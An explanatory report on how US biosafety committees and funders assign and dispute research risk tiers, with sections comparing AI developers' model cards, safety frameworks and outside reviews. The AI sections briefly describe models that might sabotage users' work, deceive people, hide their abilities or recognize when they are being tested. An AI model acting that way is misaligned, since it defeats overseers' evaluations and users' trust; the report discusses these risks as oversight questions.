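### Matching grants to minutes

In 2006, as a stronger test, Hammond requested three years of minutes from every registered committee and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at level 3 or above. He then searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory, and checked whether the minutes showed a review of each one. He found no such grants at 32 of the institutions. The table shows the results for the other 68, with percentages calculated from those 68.

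| Share of the relevant grants that appeared in the minutes | Institutions | Percentage of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3% |
| At least half, but not all | 11 | 16% |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 | 41% |
| None | 27 | 40% |

These numbers probably overstate how much research went unreviewed. Nearly three-quarters of the 100 institutions didn't routinely name the organisms in their minutes, so Hammond could have missed some reviews. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, as the guidelines allowed, so they didn't have to review a grant to study a natural pathogen. Hammond was also a campaigner with a view to defend. Still, a well-run committee could have passed his check, and only two did. For most of the rest, neither he nor NIH could tell from the minutes whether the committee had done its job.

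### The surveys of 2002 to 2010, and Virginia Tech

Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark's summary, many of the committees that answered were not training their members, and many approved research through quick reviews that left out most of the committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions reported that they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

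Undark doesn't give response rates for these surveys, so "nearly 30" can't be turned into a share of all institutions. Badly run committees may also have been less likely to answer. Even so, an institution has little reason to invent this kind of failure. It matters more than the lack of training because a committee with untrained members can still notice a dangerous project, but if researchers alone decide whether to tell the committee about their work, it may never learn what it missed, as happened at Montana State.

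NIH sometimes intervened forcefully. In 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't functioning properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had just joined and later became chair, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping."

Under Adelman, each proposal of 50 to 100 pages went to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if nobody on the committee did. The committee then discussed the researcher's experience, training and laboratory space. Adelman came to believe that committees can work well if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. But the change began only after an order from NIH, and NIH doesn't routinely look for committees that need one. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency doesn't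 audit committees, "because that isn't really our role as a funder." Instead it has given them checklists for assessing themselves, such as the *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009).

### More recent evidence

In October 2021 Undark repeated Hammond's request on a small scale, asking eight institutions in and around New York City for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them and invited a reporter to a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. The committee at SUNY Downstate never replied.

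The three meetings the reporter watched were more encouraging, and the reporter described brisk discussions of real questions. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study using a common gene therapy virus belonged at level 1 or level 2. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from mixing. These committees knew a journalist was watching and were among the few that had agreed to allow it. But one of the four institutions that sent minutes was Rockefeller, which could produce only one set in 2004.

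By then people were asking whether committees had enough staff to keep up, rather than whether committees existed. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that most committees reviewed more kinds of hazardous research than NIH required. Yet only 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, while about 85% had one for the committees that review research on animals and people.

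In spring 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed biosafety and biosecurity professionals for *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024). They sent the questionnaire to 1,096 people and received 541 full or partial replies, 520 from the United States. Institutions that did more high-risk research tended to have larger biosafety teams and better ways to report violations, such as anonymous hotlines. Of the 392 people who said how many biosafety specialists their institution had, 87 reported one or none.

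The survey also asked whether the respondent's workplace did research covered by the federal dual-use policy. Of the 407 people who answered, 50, or about one in eight, didn't know, even though the respondents were on a biosafety association's mailing lists or listed with NIH as committee contacts. Not all of the 50 had jobs that required them to know, and several may have worked at the same institution.

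*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper that drew on national surveys, interviews and workshops, reaches a similar conclusion. It praises American biosafety policy as sophisticated but finds that institutions apply it unevenly, in ways that depend heavily on their money and expertise.

### Why some committees work well

Some biosafety professionals think the critics exaggerate. Barbara Johnson, a consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programs are rare in her experience, because an institution has too much to lose from an accident or a scandal. Even Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has criticized US biosafety policy for decades, thinks the Rutgers committee he serves on works well.

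Fear of accidents motivates institutions to carry out reviews, but it works best against dangers that people expect. Most of the research is low-risk, so most missed reviews have no visible consequences, and a university can neglect its committee for years without repercussions, as Utah State and the University of Georgia apparently did. Commercial firms now run many committees for a fee, which gives them a financial reason to complete reviews, though it may also affect the reviewers' independence.

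Some municipalities have made their own rules for recombinant DNA research, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* notes. Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote NIH's standards into city law in the 1970s. In Cambridge and Boston, anyone who works with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee, whether or not NIH pays for the research.

Boston goes further, requiring all research at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest, to be approved by an independent committee that the city's public health commission convenes. City staff also inspect the laboratories. The city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk research, but had never done so when Undark wrote about it in 2022. Boston University, which runs a level 4 laboratory that many residents opposed, published all its own review committee's minutes online years before NIH required it.

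There is a little evidence that local law makes companies comply. When Hammond looked at the 20 largest independent American biotechnology companies in 2006, only five had committees registered with NIH, and only two of those released their minutes, both in Cambridge. However, Biogen Idec, also headquartered there, had no committee registered with NIH, though it may have had one that met the city's requirements.

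Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the city's rules sometimes delay research and don't necessarily make anyone safer. The health commission disagreed, arguing that its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight can't. No one has compared accident rates in Boston with those elsewhere in a way that would settle the disagreement. The city's system does ensure that someone outside the university notices if a review hasn't happened, because the most dangerous work can't start without the city's approval.

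### What minutes can show

Minutes are the main evidence that a review took place. NIH expects them to identify the organism, the host and the vector (which carries new genes into a cell), and include enough of the discussion to explain the committee's decision. They also record who attended and how the committee voted. Institutions can black out private or commercially valuable information, and details that would help a thief.

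The Wisconsin case shows why those details matter. The committee's minutes showed what the researchers were handling and at what containment level, so an outsider with a copy of NIH's guidelines could spot the apparent error. NIH had funded the research without noticing it. If the minutes had listed only a project number and the word "approved," as those of some other universities did, nobody could have told that review from a good one. The committees that kept the fullest records therefore exposed themselves to the most criticism, and a count of published mistakes would make them look worse than committees that wrote nothing down.

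The June 2025 rule requires institutions to post minutes online, so outsiders no longer have to request them repeatedly and wait months, and anyone can see when an institution has no minutes to post because its committee never meets. NIH's 2026 proposals include a fixed template for minutes, which would make a missing organism or containment level easier to notice.

Neither change catches a project that never reached the committee, because it doesn't appear in any minutes. To find it, someone has to compare the minutes with a separate list of the laboratory's projects, as Hammond did with federal grants. Online posting makes that comparison much easier, but NIH hasn't taken it on.

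### Do AI developers follow their own procedures?

AI developers don't publish minutes of the meetings where they set a model's risk tier. The nearest public record is the system card or model card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that usually comes out with the model. If a card is missing, readers can't tell whether the company ran the tests, just as they can't tell from missing minutes whether a committee did its review.

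In 2025, companies released several models before publishing their model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and published its model card on April 16. The company said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

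OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, to its highest-paying subscribers about three weeks before it published the agent's system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. OpenAI made that decision alone, and it was much like a university's decision that an experiment is exempt from review.

xAI missed its own deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but the revision didn't appear until August. In July, while the framework was still a draft, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The card followed about six weeks after the release. Like the universities that had reviewed projects by email, xAI was asking outsiders to trust a process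 for which it had shown no record.

Developers have sometimes reported their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and judged that the delay had posed little risk. Outsiders would have had almost no way to detect a lapse that small.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The best grade was Anthropic's C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The graders worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer that tested thoroughly but published little would have scored badly.

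Outsiders can match each released model to its model card, as Hammond matched grants to minutes, but there is no public list of the models that developers keep for internal use. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those models went through the evaluations that the developer's framework requires. The risk summaries that California requires don't provide an independent check, because the developer writes them.

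## What happens when reviewers or institutions disagree?

When experts disagree about a biological risk, the research funder usually decides, sometimes by answering an easier question than the one in dispute. AI developers mostly settle disputes about their own models themselves. Better procedures can narrow some disagreements and record the rest, but they take time, and the most cautious ones would delay a lot of harmless work.

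### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the fall of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each led a team that made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board advised publishing the main findings without the details that would help someone repeat the work.

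The board also wanted a secure way to give those details to people who legitimately needed them, such as public health officials. Officials came to believe they couldn't set one up quickly, if at all. Without one, keeping the details from terrorists would also keep them from health workers in countries where H5N1 was spreading.

In February 2012 the authors presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30, questioned both authors, and heard from flu specialists and security officials. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, the board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

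The two sides read Fouchier's results differently. The majority thought the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the altered virus did spread this way and seemed as harmful as its parent, which often kills people. Kawaoka's paper worried the minority less because his team had used less virulent strains.

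They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the list of mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and that existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. They added that looking for the laboratory's mutations might even distract people from more important ones.

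The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Other countries might share less with the United States if it seemed to withhold information that could protect them. A government can sensibly consider this, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the paper was.

The board could only advise. On April 19 the director of NIH announced, in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (2012), that he and the secretary of Health and Human Services had accepted the majority's view that the papers would help surveillance and didn't appear to enable direct misuse. They told the journals so. The Dutch government was running its own review of Fouchier's work and could still have reached a different decision.

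Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, had by then written to NIH to complain about the March meeting. The letter leaked, and Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received it, replied point by point. CIDRAP News covered the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and the reply in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm directs the research center that publishes CIDRAP News.

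| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| NIH chose an agenda and speakers that favored publication | NIH wanted only a rigorous discussion, and it had no record of any comments from Osterholm on the draft agenda |
| The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves | The board's own members are impartial experts, and most of them judged that the papers would not directly enable misuse |
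| Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance spoke | Officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO represented that field |
| The security briefing was incomplete and ignored careless scientists and eco-terrorists | Officials from several agencies gave the briefing, and many members found it thorough |

Patterson showed that the meeting was broader than Osterholm had suggested, but did not really answer the complaint that some speakers had a stake in the result. Osterholm voted against publishing Fouchier's paper but for publishing Kawaoka's, so he did not oppose publication in general. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought Osterholm's letter made valid points. Still, three members of the majority would have had to switch sides to produce even a tie, and no one can know whether a different agenda would have persuaded them.

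Patterson also pointed out that in March the board was judging revised papers with new evidence, and had not simply changed its mind. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board was inconsistent. The 12-to-6 split is better evidence of disagreement, since all 18 members had the same papers and heard the same presentations.

Editors flag few papers for possible dual uses, so they have few occasions to find out that they disagree. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from journals and funders. The publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, flagged 28 as having possible dual uses, and rejected none of them for that reason. It may be that very little biology is dangerous to publish, but Rappert also found that the board's 2007 framework for assessing such research specified who should review a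 paper without explaining how to weigh its possible harms against its benefits.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers led by Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID virus caused milder illness than earlier strains. They had put Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original virus and infected a type of mouse that is very sensitive to COVID. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice. Omicron killed none, and in earlier research the original virus had killed all the mice of this type.

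The *Daily Mail* reported that scientists had made a new deadly strain. The next day Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, told the news site Stat that the university should have discussed the work with the agency beforehand. The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work.

The dispute was about whether federal rules covered the experiments, which is the first decision in assigning a tier. Under the rules at the time, the government gave special review to proposals for federally funded work that might create an enhanced version of a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In *NEIDL researchers refute UK article about COVID strain*, Boston University said it didn't have to tell NIH about the experiments because it had paid for them itself and they had involved no gain of function.

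The hybrid virus was deadlier to mice than Omicron but less deadly than the original, so whether it gained anything depends on the comparison. The university's argument also relied on the result, whereas the rules were based on what researchers could reasonably anticipate before they began. Since the original virus killed every mouse, the death rate could not have shown that a hybrid was worse than the original.

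Outside experts disagreed as well. Syra Madad, an epidemiologist who sat on NSABB, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of the *New York Times* that the study seemed to meet the criteria for federal review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, didn't consider the risk particularly high, because the virus was already everywhere and had evolved well past the strains in the experiment. Both could be right, because a project can require review and still be approved.

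NIH told reporters it was looking into whether the research fell under its grant rules or the special review policy, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. But in its letter of October 20, signed by Lauer (2022), the agency asked only about funding. The researchers had thanked NIH for five grants, and NIH asked the university to explain how each one related to the experiments.

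Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, answered five days later that the researchers should not have cited three of the five grants. One had partly funded a system for building variants of the virus, which the team then used to make the hybrid. Another, held by a clinic in Florida, had paid for a technique the team borrowed, and the third had supported a program under which Saeed engineered some of the cells. Waters thought the team was right to acknowledge the other two, which had paid for laboratory instruments. In her view, the experiments themselves neither arose from the three research grants nor fell within their scope.

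So NIH had paid for important tools but, by the university's account, not for the experiment. The university promised to correct the acknowledgments. *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, Boston University's later account of the exchange, stressed that NIH's questions had nothing to do with safety. The published letters contain no ruling on whether the policy covered the hybrid virus. *Nature* published the study in January 2023, according to *Coronavirus 'chimera' made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023).

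Other laboratories had done similar work without a public rebuke. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also infected mice with coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike. An FDA spokesperson told CBS News that the agency's internal committees had approved the study and that it didn't need the special review. The FDA told the *Times* that the researchers wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that a study needs review if it could be expected to produce a more dangerous virus than exists in nature, a test that doesn't depend on the researchers' aims.

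Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch used some federal money to make coronaviruses with Omicron spikes, though the researchers mostly infected cells, which is less risky. NIH reviewed their proposals but didn't send them to the special committee and wouldn't explain why. Boston University had cited its funding and results, and the FDA had cited its intentions. A fourth laboratory planning the same experiment would have struggled to tell which of these reasons counted.

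Gillum and Vogel (2022) blamed a system in which each institution interprets federal policy for itself. They noted that biosafety staff had no public database or network for learning how other institutions had handled similar research. The July 2026 policy closes one of the gaps, because a university with federal life-science funding must now check all its research, including work it pays for itself. The university still has to decide which virus to compare a hybrid with.

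### The grants NIH suspended in 2025

After Executive Order 14292 required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, NIH suspended 40 projects it had classified as DGOF. About half were on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. NIH later suspended at least several more.

Many scientists thought the classification was wrong. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and didn't use pathogens directly.

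The order's wording helps explain how people could disagree about tuberculosis. Like the 2026 policy that grew out of it, the order addressed both what an experiment might produce and what that could do to society. Studying how tuberculosis becomes drug-resistant can easily produce a microbe that resists treatment, which is one of the listed outcomes. The effect on society is harder to judge. One reviewer might consider any harder-to-treat strain serious because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, while another might be looking for something that could cause a sudden epidemic.

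NIH settled the question by suspending the work, and kept the 40 projects suspended when the new policy came out in July 2026. The article doesn't identify who at NIH classified them, or whether the agency's scientific staff and its leaders agreed. This matters because a disagreement between NIH's specialists and its leaders would mean something different from one between NIH and the scientists whose grants it had stopped. The new independent review panel might rule on some of the projects once it is operating.

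Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, noted that scientists can't always predict what an experiment will produce. That problem will remain even with a working panel. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," in a passage that SEJ reprinted. If even he can't tell how strict the policy is, more disputes like the one over tuberculosis seem likely.

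### When outsiders disagree with an AI developer

An outside reviewer of an AI model can disagree with the developer's conclusion or only with the argument for it. In its reviews of Anthropic, the evaluation group METR has mostly disagreed only with the argument. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the danger that its models might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their users' wishes. The report concluded that the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR agreed about the level of risk but questioned parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published METR's review along with its own report.

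METR reached a similar verdict in March 2026 on Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted the overall conclusion but was concerned that the model might sometimes recognize that it was being tested. If so, good behavior in the tests would be weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

Criticism like this can matter even when it doesn't change the rating. Suppose a rating depends on the argument that the model can't tell a test from real use. The next model could be able to tell the difference without any change in test scores, and a developer that reused the argument might then give it the same rating for a reason that no longer held.

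These reviews are also a mild test of the system, because both sides reached the same conclusion. If METR had judged the risk to be high, Anthropic would still have made the decision, under whatever pressure the published review created.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted that rating but accused OpenAI of releasing the model without some of the safeguards that its own framework required at that level. The safeguards it said were missing were for misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

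OpenAI denied this. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had intended those safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law.

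The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could be sure, because OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. So even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, the answer depended on a measurement that the company admitted was indirect.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and tested whether the model met it. Boston University similarly decided that its own experiment fell outside federal policy, although it was at least interpreting rules that someone else had written. If California's attorney general sued, a judge could decide what such a rule means, but only long after the model's release.

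When other methods fail to settle what an ambiguous contract clause means, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it. If the same rule applied to AI frameworks, a developer would have to use the stronger safeguards whenever a reasonable reader could think its framework required them. This would encourage developers to write clearly, but it would also encourage them to promise less, a weakness that laws holding companies to their own frameworks already have.

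### Getting reviewers' views before they talk

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers write down their ratings before they discuss a case. Greene and colleagues, whose biosecurity experts gave such different answers about the same four projects, recommend that committee members think in private, then each share their views in full before any discussion. Otherwise the group tends to fix on the first opinion it hears, and confident or senior members can dominate. Their study gives a reason not to defer to confident members, since the experts were no more confident in their ratings than the students were.

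This takes a committee a few minutes per case if members have read the file. But people may defend a rating more stubbornly once they have written it down. Greene and colleagues based the advice on research about group decisions in general and did not test it on biosafety committees.

They also suggest asking reviewers to describe exactly what could go wrong and how. Two people who both rate a project 4 out of 5 may have different accidents in mind and want different precautions. In the study, participants' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of safeguards they endorsed. Differences in perceived risk therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how many safeguards people wanted (0.49² ≈ 0.24), so a committee that agreed about the risk could still disagree about what to do.

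For disagreements that come from missing facts, Greene and colleagues propose giving every reviewer a standard set of background information. Someone would have to compile it and keep it up to date, and any mistake in it would reach every reviewer.

### Structured elicitation

The IDEA protocol is a more formal version of the same approach. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

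1. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a private estimate, with a range.
2. The experts see one another's estimates, usually without names, and discuss the reasons for the differences with a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, typically by averaging them.

Nobody has to agree at the end. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and averaging settles any remaining disagreement.

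Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the method in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 future measurements and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and later scored the predictions against the results. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Part of the gain came from discovering that people had understood the questions differently. Differing interpretations were also a problem for the employees and experts who tried to classify systems under the EU's AI Act.

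A reef study is very different from a judgment about weapons. Its questions were answered within months, whereas the right tier for a virus or a model may never be known. Reviewers could partly address this problem by making predictions that they can check. For example, before a developer tested whether its model helps novices with laboratory work, it could ask a panel to estimate how many would succeed. The panel's record would then show whose judgment deserved more weight on questions that no test can answer.

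The way a facilitator combines estimates can also decide the tier. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a novice could complete some dangerous task with a model's help at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 21% and the median, or middle value, is 10%. If stronger safeguards apply above 15%, the committee would require them only if it used the average. Averaging gives more influence to the reviewer who said 60%, which is useful if that person knows something the others don't, but it also lets one eccentric reviewer move the result. A committee should choose its method before anyone sees the estimates.

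Two rounds of estimates and a trained facilitator would be excessive for the hundreds of routine proposals that a large university handles, but a week or two of structured review would add little time to the months it takes to train a model.

### Recorded dissent and appeals

NSABB published the minority's scientific reasons next to the majority's, so readers could see exactly where the members disagreed. If researchers later learned more about how H5N1 evolves, they could check which side had been closer to the truth. They couldn't have done that with a vote count alone. But the board's report left out Osterholm's objections to the choice of speakers, and the public learned of those only through a leak.

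An AI company could do something similar at little expense. OpenAI's chief executive, for instance, can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the company could commit to disclosing each rejection along with the group's reasons. The main drawback is that employees may soften their views if they expect them to be published. A detailed dissent about a weapons risk might also help someone build a weapon. Publishing the reasons without names, and with dangerous details removed, would largely address both problems.

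Appeals can correct mistakes, which keeping a record of them does not do. In the United States, a biologist who thinks a committee has been too strict has few options, whereas an AI developer in the EU can contest the Commission's decision to place its model in the systemic-risk category. Appeals take time and need a second set of qualified people, who are scarce in both fields.

A more serious problem is who can appeal. A scientist or company that receives a high tier has a strong incentive to appeal, but the people whom a low tier endangers usually don't know about the decision. If only applicants can appeal, the process will correct tiers that are too high but not those that are too low. US biosafety review now has roughly the opposite bias. An appeals system could avoid both biases by also letting dissenting reviewers, or an official acting for the public, appeal.

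### Choosing the higher tier when reviewers disagree

A committee can also agree in advance that a disagreement puts a case in the higher tier. How much this changes depends on the number of votes it takes. Suppose that 25% of experts would stop a project, the share that Greene and colleagues found for Insect vectors, and that a university picks five at random who vote without talking first:

| Votes needed to stop the project | Chance that a panel stops it | Chance that two panels reach opposite results |
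|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 46% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 10% | 19% |

If a single member can stop the project, a panel is much less likely to ignore a minority's warning. But panels are also less consistent with one another than under majority voting, because the result depends on whether a panel happens to include one worried person. These figures are based on the opinions of eight people, so they illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to predict what a real committee would do.

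Exactly two-thirds of the board supported publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper, so a rule requiring more than two-thirds would have blocked it.

Caution does less harm when the higher tier means extra monitoring than when it means stopping the work. If the scientists who objected are right, NIH's suspension of the tuberculosis grants has held up research on a disease that kills people every day in order to prevent an epidemic that those projects were unlikely to cause. A middle course would be to apply the stronger safeguards for a fixed period and lift them unless a second review confirmed the higher tier. That would limit the damage from a mistaken alarm, but if the reviewers were slow, the safeguards could expire on a dangerous project.

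Reviewers might avoid arguing over each case by adopting a common standard, as nuclear regulators do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a level of risk so low that it assumes nearly everyone would accept it, and requires plants to take whatever measures are needed to stay below it. Greene and colleagues think biology could adopt such a standard, but they concede that research misuse is far harder to model than a reactor accident. Reviewers who shared the standard would still have to estimate whether a project met it.

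They also propose making safeguards cheaper, so that disagreements about risk matter less. Reviewers of the Psilocybin project recommended better security more than 80% of the time, which suggests a rule that projects involving psychoactive drugs should have it unless the researchers show that they don't need it. If the only question is whether to put a lock on a freezer, a committee can buy the lock without first agreeing on the risk.

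## How are conflicts of interest handled?

US biosafety rules stop a committee member from voting on her own experiment, but they do much less about a university reviewing research that brings it money or an agency overseeing research it chose to fund. Any of these three conflicts of interest can lead to a risk tier that is too low, even if everyone is honest, because a borderline case tends to look safer to people who want it to go ahead.

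### The recusal rule

Under NIH's guidelines, members of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) may not help review or approve a project they have worked on, expect to work on, or have a direct financial interest in. A recused member may still answer the committee's questions.

Suppose a virologist on a committee of seven proposes an experiment and leaves the vote to the other six. The rules require only two of them to be from outside the university, so the other four may all work there. They can vote because they have no direct financial interest in her grant. But the university collects overhead payments on the grant, and a colleague who votes against her today may need her vote next month. If the rules excluded all university employees, only the two outsiders might be left to vote.

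Recusal doesn't address differences in rank either. Zach Adelman, who led the rebuilt committee at Virginia Tech, was seeking tenure when he became chair, and tenure requires senior colleagues' approval. He told Undark that he sometimes had to tell senior researchers their work fell short, and that these conversations could become confrontational. Outside members don't depend on the university for promotion, but Undark found that they are often scientists or biosafety experts themselves, so they may know enough to object but share the researchers' outlook.

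### NIH and the EcoHealth grant

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. When the government paused funding for the riskiest flu, SARS and MERS experiments that October, NIAID had to decide whether the pause applied to a project it was already paying for.

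The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes how NIAID decided whether the pause on gain-of-function funding applied to EcoHealth's research. On May 28, 2016, NIAID staff told EcoHealth that its latest progress report described work that might fall under the pause, and asked for more information. EcoHealth answered on June 8 that the hybrid viruses it planned to make were highly unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop and notify NIAID if any of them grew faster than certain benchmarks. On July 7, NIAID decided that the pause didn't apply and adopted a stopping rule much like the one EcoHealth had suggested.

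The grant was on the agenda of a weekly NIAID meeting about such research, so the decision probably didn't rest with one official. But the officials who decided worked for the institute that had funded the project, and they relied on the grantee's own explanation of the risk.

When departmental review replaced the pause, NIAID reassessed the grant and concluded in July 2018 that the experiments didn't need that review either. But it added a condition to the next year's award that EcoHealth had to tell NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain. Further work might then have to go to the department.

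The condition depended on EcoHealth reporting its results and on NIH noticing if it didn't. EcoHealth's progress report for that year was due at the end of September 2019. Department policy gave NIH 30 days to ask about a late report, but NIH didn't ask until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report that August, and NIH concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the limit.

EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report doesn't count as immediate notification. They also found that NIH had never clearly explained how or how soon EcoHealth should notify it. NIH told the auditors it didn't believe either year's experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

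The auditors didn't assess the science, so their findings aren't evidence that NIAID was wrong in 2016 or 2018. They also didn't blame the late report on a conflict of interest, and an overworked office with no stake in the research could have lost track of it too. But nobody outside NIH was responsible for checking, so almost two years passed before anyone followed up on a missing report about possibly dangerous work.

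NIH also cut off the grant improperly. In April 2020 it cited concerns that the Wuhan institute might have been involved in releasing the COVID virus, and five days later it terminated the grant "for convenience." Federal rules didn't allow termination for that reason, and NIH didn't tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July it withdrew the termination and suspended the grant instead. Controlling the money gave NIH power over EcoHealth but didn't ensure that NIH would use that power properly.

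### The mpox experiment

In 2022 Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, told *Science* that he planned to put genes from a deadly strain of the mpox virus into a milder strain that Axios (2024) describes as more transmissible. NIH employed Moss, ran the biosafety committee and paid for the work.

Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated an mpox experiment and believed it could have produced a virus that killed 10% to 15% of the people it infected, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. The experiment would still have fallen outside the official definition of gain-of-function research, because mpox didn't count as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

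For nearly a year and a half, NIH and its parent department, HHS, told the investigators that nobody had formally proposed the experiment. But minutes showed that NIH's own biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents About Risky MPVX*. The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research* reports that HHS acknowledged the approval only after the investigators threatened a subpoena.

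HHS responded that NIH had never carried out the experiment and that the investigators knew this. The staff report said that HHS had produced no evidence for the claim, and that NIH had revoked the approval only after the questions began.

One party's staff wrote the report in the middle of a dispute, and the approval alone doesn't show that the biosafety committee did its job badly. The false denials are more troubling. NIH would normally investigate if a university gave a false account of what its committee had approved, but here NIH's own account was false, and Congress took more than a year to establish a fact recorded in the biosafety committee's minutes.

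### How few projects NIH referred

By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects for departmental review, and neither the EcoHealth work nor the mpox experiment was among them. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the first three referrals all came from NIAID. Two were flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the pause had interrupted.

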